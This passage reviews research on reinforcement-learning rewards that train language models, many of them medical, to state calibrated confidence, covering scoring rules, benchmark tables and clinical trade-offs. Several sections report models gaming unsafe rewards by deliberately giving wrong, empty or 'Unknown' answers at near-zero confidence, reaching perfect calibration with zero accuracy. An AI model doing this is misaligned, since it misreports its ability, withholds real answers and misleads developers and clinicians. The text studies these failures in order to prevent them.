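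When a model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right, $p$, its expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, so the reward gives no incentive to get questions wrong on purpose. It does slightly favor guessing over abstaining. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" at zero confidence earns 0. Removing this incentive requires a separate reward for abstention.

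In GRPO, the effect appears within each group of answers. Suppose two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have confidences of 0.9 and 0.3. The rewards are 0.99, 0.84, −0.81 and −0.09, with a mean of about 0.23. Damani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are about 0.76, 0.61, −1.04 and −0.32. Training therefore discourages the confident error about three times as strongly as the hesitant one, whereas a binary reward would penalize both equally.

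### When a wrong answer earns more

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its highest expected score for a given answer by reporting its actual confidence in that answer. It may still score higher by giving a different answer that it thinks is less likely to be correct.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so a model that states 99% and is wrong loses 4.6. Adding 1 for correctness, to reward accuracy too, can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right averages 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns about 0.

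| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Deliberately wrong, confidence near 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the logarithmic version of the reward, the model earns more on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Hard diagnoses often fall in that range, and a doctor may well want to hear a suggestion that has a 50% chance of being correct.

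Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of reward hacking. They let the reward be any smooth function $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. It never pays to misstate confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose if and only if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{1-c} = \frac{-g'(c)}{c} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0).$$

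The condition on the slopes $f'$ and $g'$ keeps the figures honest. At 70%, for example, a slightly higher figure must cost a wrong answer 7/3 as much as it gains a right one. An answer that is right seven times in ten then gains nothing by moving its figure either way. The condition at zero confidence keeps the answers honest, because a right answer there must earn at least as much as a wrong one. (Strictly, $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the values that the rewards approach as confidence nears 0.)

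The Brier version meets both conditions, with $f(0) = g(0) = 0$. The logarithmic version fails because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Doubling the Brier penalty also breaks the rule. A right answer at zero confidence would then earn −1, and the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. A binary reward passes only in a weak sense, because it never favors a wrong answer but gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states.

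Safe rewards can be built from the exam scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. On an exam where a correct answer earns one point, an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points and a blank scores zero, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Suppose a model takes many such exams with different thresholds and answers only those whose threshold is below its stated confidence. Tan and colleagues proved that any weighted sum of the results satisfies their conditions. The Brier version uses weights of $2(1-t)$, which give more weight to exams with smaller penalties for errors.

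### Do models exploit the unsafe rewards?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a range of rewards. One set of questions came from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed two paragraphs at random, which makes a question harder if the answer depends on them. The other two sets in the table are mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
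|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus double Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The double penalty cut accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions by about a sixth and on hard ones by more than half, which is consistent with the model giving up mainly where it was unsure. At the end of that run, the model answered one question confidently in all eight attempts. On another, it gave replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 in six attempts and real answers at 60% or 70% confidence in the other two. A developer who looked only at the confidence figures might mistake this for appropriate caution.

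Models don't always exploit unsafe rewards. On BigMath, the double penalty made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B exploited the unsafe rewards on HotpotQA but not on DeepMath. Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic version with a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA and found only a small loss of accuracy (59.5% compared with 62.1%). But in a toy task built to keep the model uncertain, accuracy fell to zero with the same reward and reached 34.4% with the Brier version. Whether a model exploits the reward probably depends on how often its best answer falls below the threshold and on whether it happens to try giving up.

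There are simple safeguards. Tan and colleagues shrank the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size and kept the model from stating a confidence below about 0.5%. Accuracy then stayed close to the level reached with the binary reward. *CalibraRL* (2026) also uses a Brier penalty but caps the reward for a wrong answer at −1, so a model can't gain by giving a wrong answer with low confidence.

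### A linear reward for medical images

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied a confidence reward to questions about medical images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on worked reasoning and then used GRPO with rewards for the format, the right answer and confidence. The confidence part is

$$R_{\text{conf}} = z\,c - 0.5\,(1-z)\,c.$$

A right answer earns its confidence and a wrong one loses half of it. This sounds reasonable, but the expected value is

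$$p\,c - 0.5\,(1-p)\,c = (1.5p - 0.5)\,c,$$

which is a straight line in $c$. If $p$ is above one third, the best confidence is 100%, and if it is below one third, the best is 0. An answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.04 at the honest figure and 0.10 at full confidence. A larger penalty would only move the switching point (a penalty of 1 puts it at one half), because no straight line peaks in between. The linear adjustment by Leng and colleagues has the same flaw.

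Yet the reported results are good. The table compares the model's results on each question set with the best figure from any of six other medical models. The last column estimates the model's average confidence as accuracy plus ECE.

| Question set | Accuracy | Best other accuracy | ECE | Best other ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 76.7% | 67.9% | 0.202 | 0.264 | 97% |
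| SLAKE (mostly radiology) | 87.3% | 83.1% | 0.115 | 0.181 | 99% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 68.9% | 65.2% | 0.290 | 0.383 | 98% |

The last column suggests how ECE can improve despite a faulty incentive. The model seems almost fully confident about everything, as the reward encourages. ECE can then fall simply because accuracy rises, without the model getting better at signaling doubt, as in some of Leng and colleagues' PPO runs. The sum in that column was already between 97% and 100% for the original model, before any training.

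Du and colleagues found that confidence rose during training, and they take the lower ECE as evidence that the increase was justified. It was justified on average, but a radiologist using a model that is right 87% of the time and about 99% confident in every answer can't tell which 13% to check. The paper doesn't report AUC, which would show whether wrong answers had lower confidence. It also doesn't compare training with and without the confidence term, so the gains in accuracy may come entirely from the other rewards and the worked examples.

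Du and colleagues measure confidence by averaging the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its final answer, rather than having it write a figure. This is part of the difficulty, because the model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning by then, so the words that follow are nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani and colleagues tried the same measure on their binary-reward model and got an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA.

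The paper also reports that its model had the lowest hallucination rate of those compared. But the formula for this rate divides by output length, so a longer output lowers the rate even if the share of fabricated content stays the same.

### Results with the Brier reward

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with both, one or neither of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence figure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

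| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
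| Brier score alone | 0% | 0.00 | – | 0% | 0.00 | – |

Compared with a binary reward, the Brier version lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, but it also lowered accuracy by about one point. It did slightly better than a second model of the same size that the researchers trained only to judge the first one's answers. On unfamiliar questions, binary training made calibration worse than no training (0.46 compared with 0.40), while the Brier version brought ECE down to 0.21, which is still a large error. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

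The last row is for a model that had already learned to answer and was then trained only for calibration, using the Brier score. It soon began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which resulted in a perfect ECE but zero accuracy.

The written analysis helps a little. When the researchers told the trained model to skip it, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the same analysis to the binary-reward model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit comes from the reward, not the instruction to reflect.

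Wang and colleagues repeated the method on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and a different set of mathematics problems. ECE was 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on general questions, compared with 0.32 and 0.52 for a binary reward. But the model's confidence stayed bunched at a few high values. Accuracy fell by 39 points from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, but average confidence fell by only 10.

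Their explanation is that RL can reinforce only the outputs a model produces. Before training, the model gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of its answers. If it almost never writes "30%", it is almost never rewarded for writing it, even when 30% would be the right figure. They showed mathematically that training pushes the model toward a given figure in proportion to how often the model already uses it.

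To fix this, the researchers fine-tune the model before RL. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the overall success rate and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model practices giving low figures too. Starting RL from the fine-tuned model lowered ECE further, to 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on general questions, and accuracy rose slightly.

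In a few runs by Tan and colleagues, the stated confidence settled near 10 out of 100 while accuracy kept improving. In one example, the model explained that its answer came directly from a source, then wrote "10", probably using a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the repeated runs didn't have this problem, but a patient who read such a reply wouldn't know whether to believe the explanation or the number.

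### Training the figure and leaving the answer alone

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to give the model no chance to make them. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had the model answer first and then treated the answer as fixed. The reward applied only to the confidence figure, a whole number from 0 to 10, and was simply the logarithmic score. Training can then change the figure but has no direct incentive to change the answer, so the loophole in the logarithmic score doesn't matter. (They set a floor on the probabilities to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.)

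After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on trivia questions, its ECE on such questions fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The model was then tested on MedQA, although its training had included no medical data set.

| MedQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.7% | 0.448 | 0.51 |
| Separate confidence classifier | 50.5% | 0.210 | 0.55 |
| Trained confidence figure | 51.6% | 0.115 | 0.66 |

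The original model answered about half the questions correctly, and its confidence was uninformative. Training on trivia made its confidence moderately informative. The differences are too large to be chance and suggest that some of what the model learned about its own reliability carries over to medicine. The model may also have partly learned to be less confident in general, which would lower ECE by itself but wouldn't explain the rise in AUC.

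In the same paper, ECE did not reflect an improvement on common-sense questions. It barely changed (0.282 before, 0.293 after), but AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

An AUC of 0.66 is still modest for deciding which medical answers to trust, and multiple-choice exam questions are easier to score than a consultation. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also got good results when a question had several answers that each needed a confidence figure. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses the logarithmic score for whole reports and single sentences. Bani-Harouni and colleagues warn that people may trust a model too much because it states a number. A figure of 90% can be accurate over thousands of patients and still accompany a serious mistake in one of them.

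All these methods calibrate the confidence figure to whether the verifier marks the answer correct. If the reference answer is 5 mg when the dose depends on the patient's weight, a model can learn to state 95% confidence in "5 mg" and count as perfectly calibrated.

### Leaning toward too much or too little confidence

Developers can still choose among the safe rewards according to which mistake they want to penalize more. The Brier version penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points and understating it by 20 points equally. Tan and colleagues constructed rewards that penalize one more than the other. One that penalizes overconfidence more gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It weights the thresholds of the imaginary exams equally, so strict exams count for more than they do in the Brier version. The table shows the average loss for an answer with a 70% chance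 of being right.

| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning toward overconfidence | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Leaning toward underconfidence | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The overconfident example belongs to a family with an adjustable setting, which is 4 here. In every case, the honest 70% is still the best figure. The lean matters only when the model can't work out the right figure, which is likely for unfamiliar patients.

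The trained models' confidence broadly followed the direction each reward leaned. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, Gemma 4 E2B's average confidence was 59 points too high after binary training, 39 points too high with the reward that leaned furthest toward overconfidence, and 2 points too high with the reward in the table that leaned toward underconfidence. The pattern wasn't strict, since the Brier version left the model 6 points underconfident and another reward that leaned toward underconfidence left it 9 points overconfident.

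Rewarding underconfidence sometimes lowered accuracy. For Qwen2.5-3B on hard DeepMath problems, accuracy was 29.2% with the underconfident reward, compared with 39.8% with the Brier version and 41.9% with a binary reward. On the other question sets, accuracy fell by three points or less. Tan and colleagues suggest that training favored low-confidence answers early on, which left the model fewer right answers to learn from because those answers were more often wrong.

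The choice of reward also affected how often the model abstained. Before training, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 27% of the hardest HotpotQA questions. Training with a binary reward cut that to 6%, while the Brier version left it at 25% and the underconfident reward at 26%. None of these rewards scores declining higher than an honest guess, but under the Brier version a guess that is unlikely to be right earns very little, which may be why the model kept declining about as often.

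In a clinic, the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence depend on how people use the confidence figure. Suppose a pharmacist checks every dose that the model gives with less than 90% confidence. If the model states 90% for doses that are right only 80% of the time, one in five of those doses is wrong and goes unchecked. If it states 85% for doses that are right 95% of the time, the pharmacist checks about 20 doses for each error found. For anticoagulants, where a wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed, the extra checking seems well worth it.

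A confidence figure that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high when checking takes time that the patient doesn't have. If a model correctly identifies a stroke but states 60% confidence when it should state 90%, staff may wait for a second opinion while the brain is losing blood supply. Staff who see too many low figures could also learn to ignore them, including justified ones.

A reward that favors either high or low confidence figures imposes the same trade-off on every use of the model. It is probably better to train for figures that are as accurate as possible and let each clinic set its own thresholds, such as 95% for an anticoagulant dose and 30% for calling the stroke team. Each clinic would first need to measure calibration on its own patients, because the experiments on unfamiliar questions show how much calibration can worsen.

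## Uncertainty in the model and uncertainty in the case

A pharmacist who reads a model's answer of "5 mg twice daily, 60% sure" can't tell why the confidence is only 60%, and the right next step depends on the reason. The model may not have learned the dosing rule, the evidence may be inconclusive, or the question may omit a fact needed to choose the dose.

### Three reasons for doubt

| Reason | Clinical example | What would help |
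|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | The patient takes ketoconazole, and the model doesn't remember how the apixaban label adjusts the dose. | Reading the label |
| The findings don't settle the matter for anyone | Two sonographers look at the same ultrasound image of a breast lump and disagree about its outline. | Reporting the ambiguity, and perhaps a biopsy |
| A needed fact is missing | An 82-year-old asks for an apixaban dose without giving a weight or creatinine. | Asking for both |

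The categories overlap a little. A biopsy result that nobody has yet is also a missing fact, like the 82-year-old's weight, but the weight can be measured right away.

A better model would remove only the first kind of uncertainty. If 60% of the 82-year-olds who ask this question should take 5 mg, even a model that has memorized the label can't honestly report more than 60% confidence in that dose until it has more information about the patient.

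A single confidence figure doesn't show why an answer is uncertain, and a proper scoring rule gives the model no incentive to explain. Under correctness minus the Brier score, the expected reward depends only on the stated confidence and the chance of being right. If that chance is 60% in all three examples, the model does best by stating 60% each time, for an average reward of 0.36.

### How overconfident medical models are

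Recent measurements suggest that many models handle even the single figure badly. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave 500 MedMCQA questions to five models, all of which now have newer successors. In some runs they added a warning to the prompt. The strongest version said the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis. In another experiment they replaced the right answer with "insufficient information".

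| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence after strongest warning | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence without the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 89.5% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 97.1% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

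On the ordinary questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident and the other four models were overconfident, Mistral-7B by nearly 50 points. The warnings barely changed any model's confidence, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues consider a failure to account for uncertainty. That seems unfair, because the warnings removed nothing from the questions and accuracy hardly changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

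Removing the right answer is a better test, though it leaves the clinical facts in the question unchanged. A model that knows the right answer might reasonably reject "insufficient information" and pick the closest remaining option, but it should at least become less confident. GPT-5's average confidence fell by 12 points, while GPT-4o's fell by fewer than 5. GPT-4o chose a wrong option with high confidence on 42.8% of the questions, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5.

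Reliability also varies between medical specialties. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate, at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, with an accuracy of about 85%, was better calibrated. On questions about procedures and operations, the most accurate model was the worst calibrated and the worst at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A good average ECE for medical questions can therefore hide a specialty in which the confidence figures are misleading.

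The best measure of doubt in that study was how much a model's answers varied when it was asked the same question ten times. Testoni and Calixto came fairly close with a simple formula based on signs of hesitation in the model's reasoning, namely its length, how many questions the model asked itself and how often it wrote "Wait". For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the formula had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the ten answers and 0.66 for the average probability of the answer's words. The reasoning evidently contains useful information about doubt, and training could teach a model to include it in the answer.

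### Doubt in the model

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (March 2026) introduced ConRad, a method that trains a model to state its confidence in its own chest X-ray reports. It starts from MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. In one version, the model writes a report and then a confidence score from 0 to 10 for the whole report. In the other, it writes a confidence score after every sentence.

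For whole reports, the reward is a logarithmic score based on GREEN:

$$R = s\,\ln c + (1-s)\,\ln(1-c)$$

Here $s$ is the report's GREEN score and $c$ is the stated confidence, both from 0 to 1. The researchers also multiply the reward by 100. Without that scaling, if a report's GREEN score is 0.25, a confidence of 3 out of 10 gets a reward of −0.57 and a confidence of 9 gets −1.75. The stated confidence is a prediction of the report's quality, not the probability that the whole report is right. For single sentences, $s$ is 1 if the radiologist's report supports the finding and 0 if it doesn't. As in *Rewarding Doubt*, training adjusts only the stated confidence.

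Report-level ECE fell from 0.642 to 0.106. Much of this drop probably came from lower confidence scores overall, since the untrained model's average confidence was about 90%, judging by its ECE, while its average GREEN score was 0.26. But the correlation between confidence and GREEN also rose from 0.14 to 0.43, so the trained model's confidence was somewhat better at separating better reports from worse ones.

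Sentence-level ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239, which is still a large error, and AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.63. Fine-tuning on examples with the correct figures didn't help (ECE was 0.446). Each example had a yes-or-no target, so it could teach the model only the two extremes, whereas a reward can make 6 out of 10 the best figure for a doubtful sentence.

Three clinical raters then scored every sentence in 50 reports on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept". The correlation between the model's confidence and the raters' average score for a report was 0.27, up from 0.07 before training. When a report counted as acceptable only if most raters accepted every sentence, the correlation was 0.10. The paper describes the confidence figures as well aligned with clinicians' judgment. That is too strong, because with only 50 reports, correlations this small could be due to chance.

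The researchers also tested what happens if a program deletes the doubtful sentences.

| Sentences kept | Number | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42% |
| Confidence of 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| Confidence of 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| Confidence of 10 | 53 | 64% |

Deleting doubtful sentences makes the remaining ones more reliable, but the reports lose most of their content. Keeping only the sentences at full confidence lowered the average GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097. The paper therefore recommends marking doubtful sentences for review instead of deleting them. But a radiologist who checked every sentence with a confidence below 8 would still have to check two thirds of all sentences, and 44% of the unchecked ones would lack support in the reference report.

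ConRad's figures also don't separate the three reasons for doubt, although a radiologist would respond differently to each. Suppose the model writes "The left effusion has grown" with a confidence of 3. The model may be bad at judging effusions, the image may be unclear to anyone, or the model may have no earlier scan to compare it with.

### Learning to notice missing evidence

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfiDx, a set of diagnostic models trained to recognize when a patient's record doesn't contain enough evidence for a firm diagnosis. The models learn this from examples, without RL.

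The researchers started with hospital notes and the official diagnostic criteria for each disease. Language-model agents marked the passages in each note that met a criterion. For half of the notes, the researchers masked some of those passages, and experts checked that the most likely diagnosis stayed the same. The model had to learn to name the diagnosis, explain it, recognize whether the evidence was complete, and explain any doubt. The dataset had about 24,000 notes covering 12 diseases, and the four base models each had 70 billion parameters.

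In one example, a note pointed to acute liver failure, but that diagnosis requires that the patient have no history of cirrhosis, which the note didn't establish. The patient could instead have had cirrhosis that suddenly got worse, which needs different treatment. The original Llama model gave a wrong diagnosis, while the fine-tuned one gave the right diagnosis and explained why it was uncertain. This explanation is much more useful than "70% sure", because the doctor can see from it what to find out.

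On the paper's accuracy measure for recognizing uncertain cases, the best untrained model scored 5.7% and the fine-tuned ones scored 59.4% to 65.8%. Explaining the uncertainty was much harder. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on that task from an average of 1.7% to between 21.4% and 24.5%, so the models often noticed that evidence was missing but didn't correctly identify it. On notes from another hospital system, accuracy averaged 49.7% for recognition and 16.2% for explanation.

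Zhou and colleagues define diagnostic uncertainty to include ambiguous signs, inconclusive tests and missing facts, but masking a passage creates only a missing fact. A model could do well on masked notes without learning to recognize a test result that is present but inconclusive. Gaps in real notes may also differ from those researchers create by masking complete ones.

### Radiologists' hedges as examples

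Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, used the doubts radiologists express in their reports to train a chest X-ray model based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They first fine-tuned it on about 101,000 images to find the regions that radiologists had described with words such as "may", "likely" or "cannot exclude". They then used about 1,900 worked examples to teach it to look at a region again after writing a doubtful sentence about it.

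The final stage, GRPO, used four rewards: format, agreement with the radiologist's findings, consistency between the reasoning and the conclusion, and the second look. None of them measures whether the model's doubts match the radiologist's. To score the second look, a program measures how well the chosen region of the image matches the sentence that follows, then subtracts the average match for random regions of the same size. A match of 0.42 against a random average of 0.35 would earn 0.07. A report without a second look earns 0 for this reward.

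RL raised the share of cases in which the model looked again from 25.5% to 51.6%. The researchers considered a second look necessary in 35% of cases, and in those the share rose from 25.6% to 64.3%. Before RL, the model looked again about as often when it was necessary as when it wasn't, while afterward its choice of when to look again was somewhat better than chance. However, an appendix to the paper gives the final overall share as 74.5%, and with that figure the choice would be no better than chance.

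### Varied answers to ambiguous images

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look-Closer-Then-Diagnose*, tried to reproduce disagreement among sonographers. They labeled liver images by whether two sonographers agreed, and breast images by whether the existing description was hesitant. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples in which the reasoning zooms in on the lesion. The examples use definite language for clear images and cautious language for ambiguous ones.

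During GRPO, the model answers eight times for each image. If the image is clear, the group earns a reward when at least six answers match and are correct. If the image is ambiguous, the group earns the reward when no answer appears more than five times. Separate rewards cover the format, lesion location and, for clear images only, the correct answer.

The group reward can't affect training unless the researchers' program differs from the formula in their paper. All eight answers receive the same amount, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. For example, if the other rewards in a group of four answers are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, adding 0.5 to each leaves them as far from the mean as before.

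Yet the full method did have an effect. On liver images, the model's consistency matched the image's label (clear or ambiguous) 67.9% of the time, compared with 55.1% after fine-tuning and 56.1% after RL that rewarded accuracy without the group term. The accuracy reward might explain this, since it applies only to clear images and nothing pushes the model toward a single answer on ambiguous ones.

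Even if the method works, varied answers don't help a clinician who sees only one. Suppose the model would describe a lesion's outline as smooth in five of eight attempts and irregular in three. The clinician gets one of these descriptions, and a colleague who asks the same question may get the other. Neither learns that the image is ambiguous unless the software samples several answers and shows how they split, which takes several times as much computing. The model could also express doubt in a single answer by using the cautious wording from its fine-tuning examples, but the reward doesn't check the wording, and the main measurements cover only consistency. A more direct method would reward an answer for stating that experts might disagree about the image.

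### From figures to words

Patients may find "probably" easier to understand than "70%". Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use RL to train a model's confidence figures, then have another model turn the figures into words (*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*).

The researchers sample several answers to a question and estimate the model's inner confidence in each sentence from how consistently the samples agree with it. A stated confidence figure is faithful if it is close to that estimate, whether or not the sentence is true. GRPO training rewards faithful figures, along with correct answers, ordinary calibration and the right format.

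The metacognitive part asks the model to predict what share of its figures are faithful. If the true share is $F$ and the prediction is $\hat F$, the accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

When an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, training multiplies the difference by $1 + Z$. Suppose three of an answer's four figures are faithful, so $F$ = 0.75, and its faithfulness reward is 0.2 above average. A prediction of 0.95 gives $Z$ = 0.96 and raises the 0.2 to 0.39. A poor prediction of 0.25 gives $Z$ = 0.75 and raises it to 0.35.

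The researchers trained the models on 2,000 general factual questions and tested them on held-out questions from the same set and on nine other question sets and tasks, none specifically clinical. On a scale where 1 is perfectly faithful, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.60 before training, 0.77 after ordinary RL and 0.84 with the metacognitive part. Qwen3-8B scored 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83. The self-assessment may not explain the whole improvement, because even a poor prediction nearly doubles the weight of above-average faithfulness, as the example shows.

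In the second stage, a program matches each figure with suitable phrases, and a separate language model works them into the text. Liu and colleagues keep this step out of RL because RL tends to settle on a few phrases, and the usual measures of faithfulness don't penalize repeating the same hedge. The wording can also vary by reader without retraining. Human judges preferred the results to those of an earlier fine-tuning method at least 95% of the time on naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit with the context.

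A drawback of faithfulness in medicine is that a model that gives the same wrong dose every time still counts as faithful when it states that dose firmly. The reward for ordinary calibration should limit this problem but may not remove it. The rewriting step also receives a confidence figure without the reason behind it, so it can turn "5 mg, 60%" into "probably 5 mg" but has no basis for adding "unless your creatinine is high".

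### Specific doubt and stock disclaimers

A reward can easily encourage the wrong kind of doubt. If a rubric gives points for acknowledging uncertainty in the apixaban question, "I may be wrong, so please consult your doctor" could earn the same credit as "I can't choose between 5 mg and 2.5 mg without your weight and creatinine". The first is easier to learn because it fits every question. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, scores improved most on the safety disclaimer criteria.

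Models can hedge more even when no reward encourages it. Chen and colleagues counted words expressing doubt in radiologists' reports and in the output of UR2-MLLM.

| Uses per 1,000 words | Radiologists | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appears" | 2.03 | 4.34 | 8.11 |
| "suggestive of" | 0.49 | 2.17 | 4.74 |

The worked examples probably started this, since each second look in them follows a sentence with a hedge from a short list. RL may have reinforced the pattern because a second look can earn a reward. But that can't be the only cause, since "appears" still rose, to 6.65, when the researchers removed that reward. Hedges became much more common, but not clearly more informative. A GPT-4o judge rated their placement 2.38 out of 5 before RL and 2.56 after it, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 reports.

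One way to tell specific doubt from a stock disclaimer is to change the case. If the model receives the patient's weight and creatinine, its doubt about them should disappear, but a disclaimer would probably stay. The ConfiDx data, which pairs masked and complete versions of a note, could be used for a reward based on this difference. A model could gain a point for expressing doubt about the masked version and lose a point for expressing the same doubt about the complete one. A disclaimer on both would earn 0, while doubt expressed only when the fact is missing would earn 1. None of the studies in this section tried such a reward.

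### How people respond to expressed doubt

Small differences in wording can change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers to general questions that began with different phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". These figures are rough, because they all seem to be multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Still, a hedge can have a stronger effect than a developer intends. If a model is right 40% of the time when it writes "I'm not sure", readers who almost always ignore those answers will miss many correct ones.

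Kim and colleagues (2024) also found that phrasing matters. In their study, as described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang ran a controlled experiment with 192 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four of them. People could also follow links or search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words to which the model had assigned lower probability.

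| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in their own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| Score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. The shaded words were meant to show people where the AI was unsure, but they made people agree with it more often. Scores for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers but also made them check less. People who saw these scores clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the group that saw no uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores seemed informative enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

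These results don't rule out a benefit from better confidence figures. The researchers deliberately used typical uncertainty estimates, which often show too much confidence in wrong answers, so participants had little reliable information about which answers to doubt. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The three displays also used scores produced in different ways, so the level of detail may not fully explain the differences.

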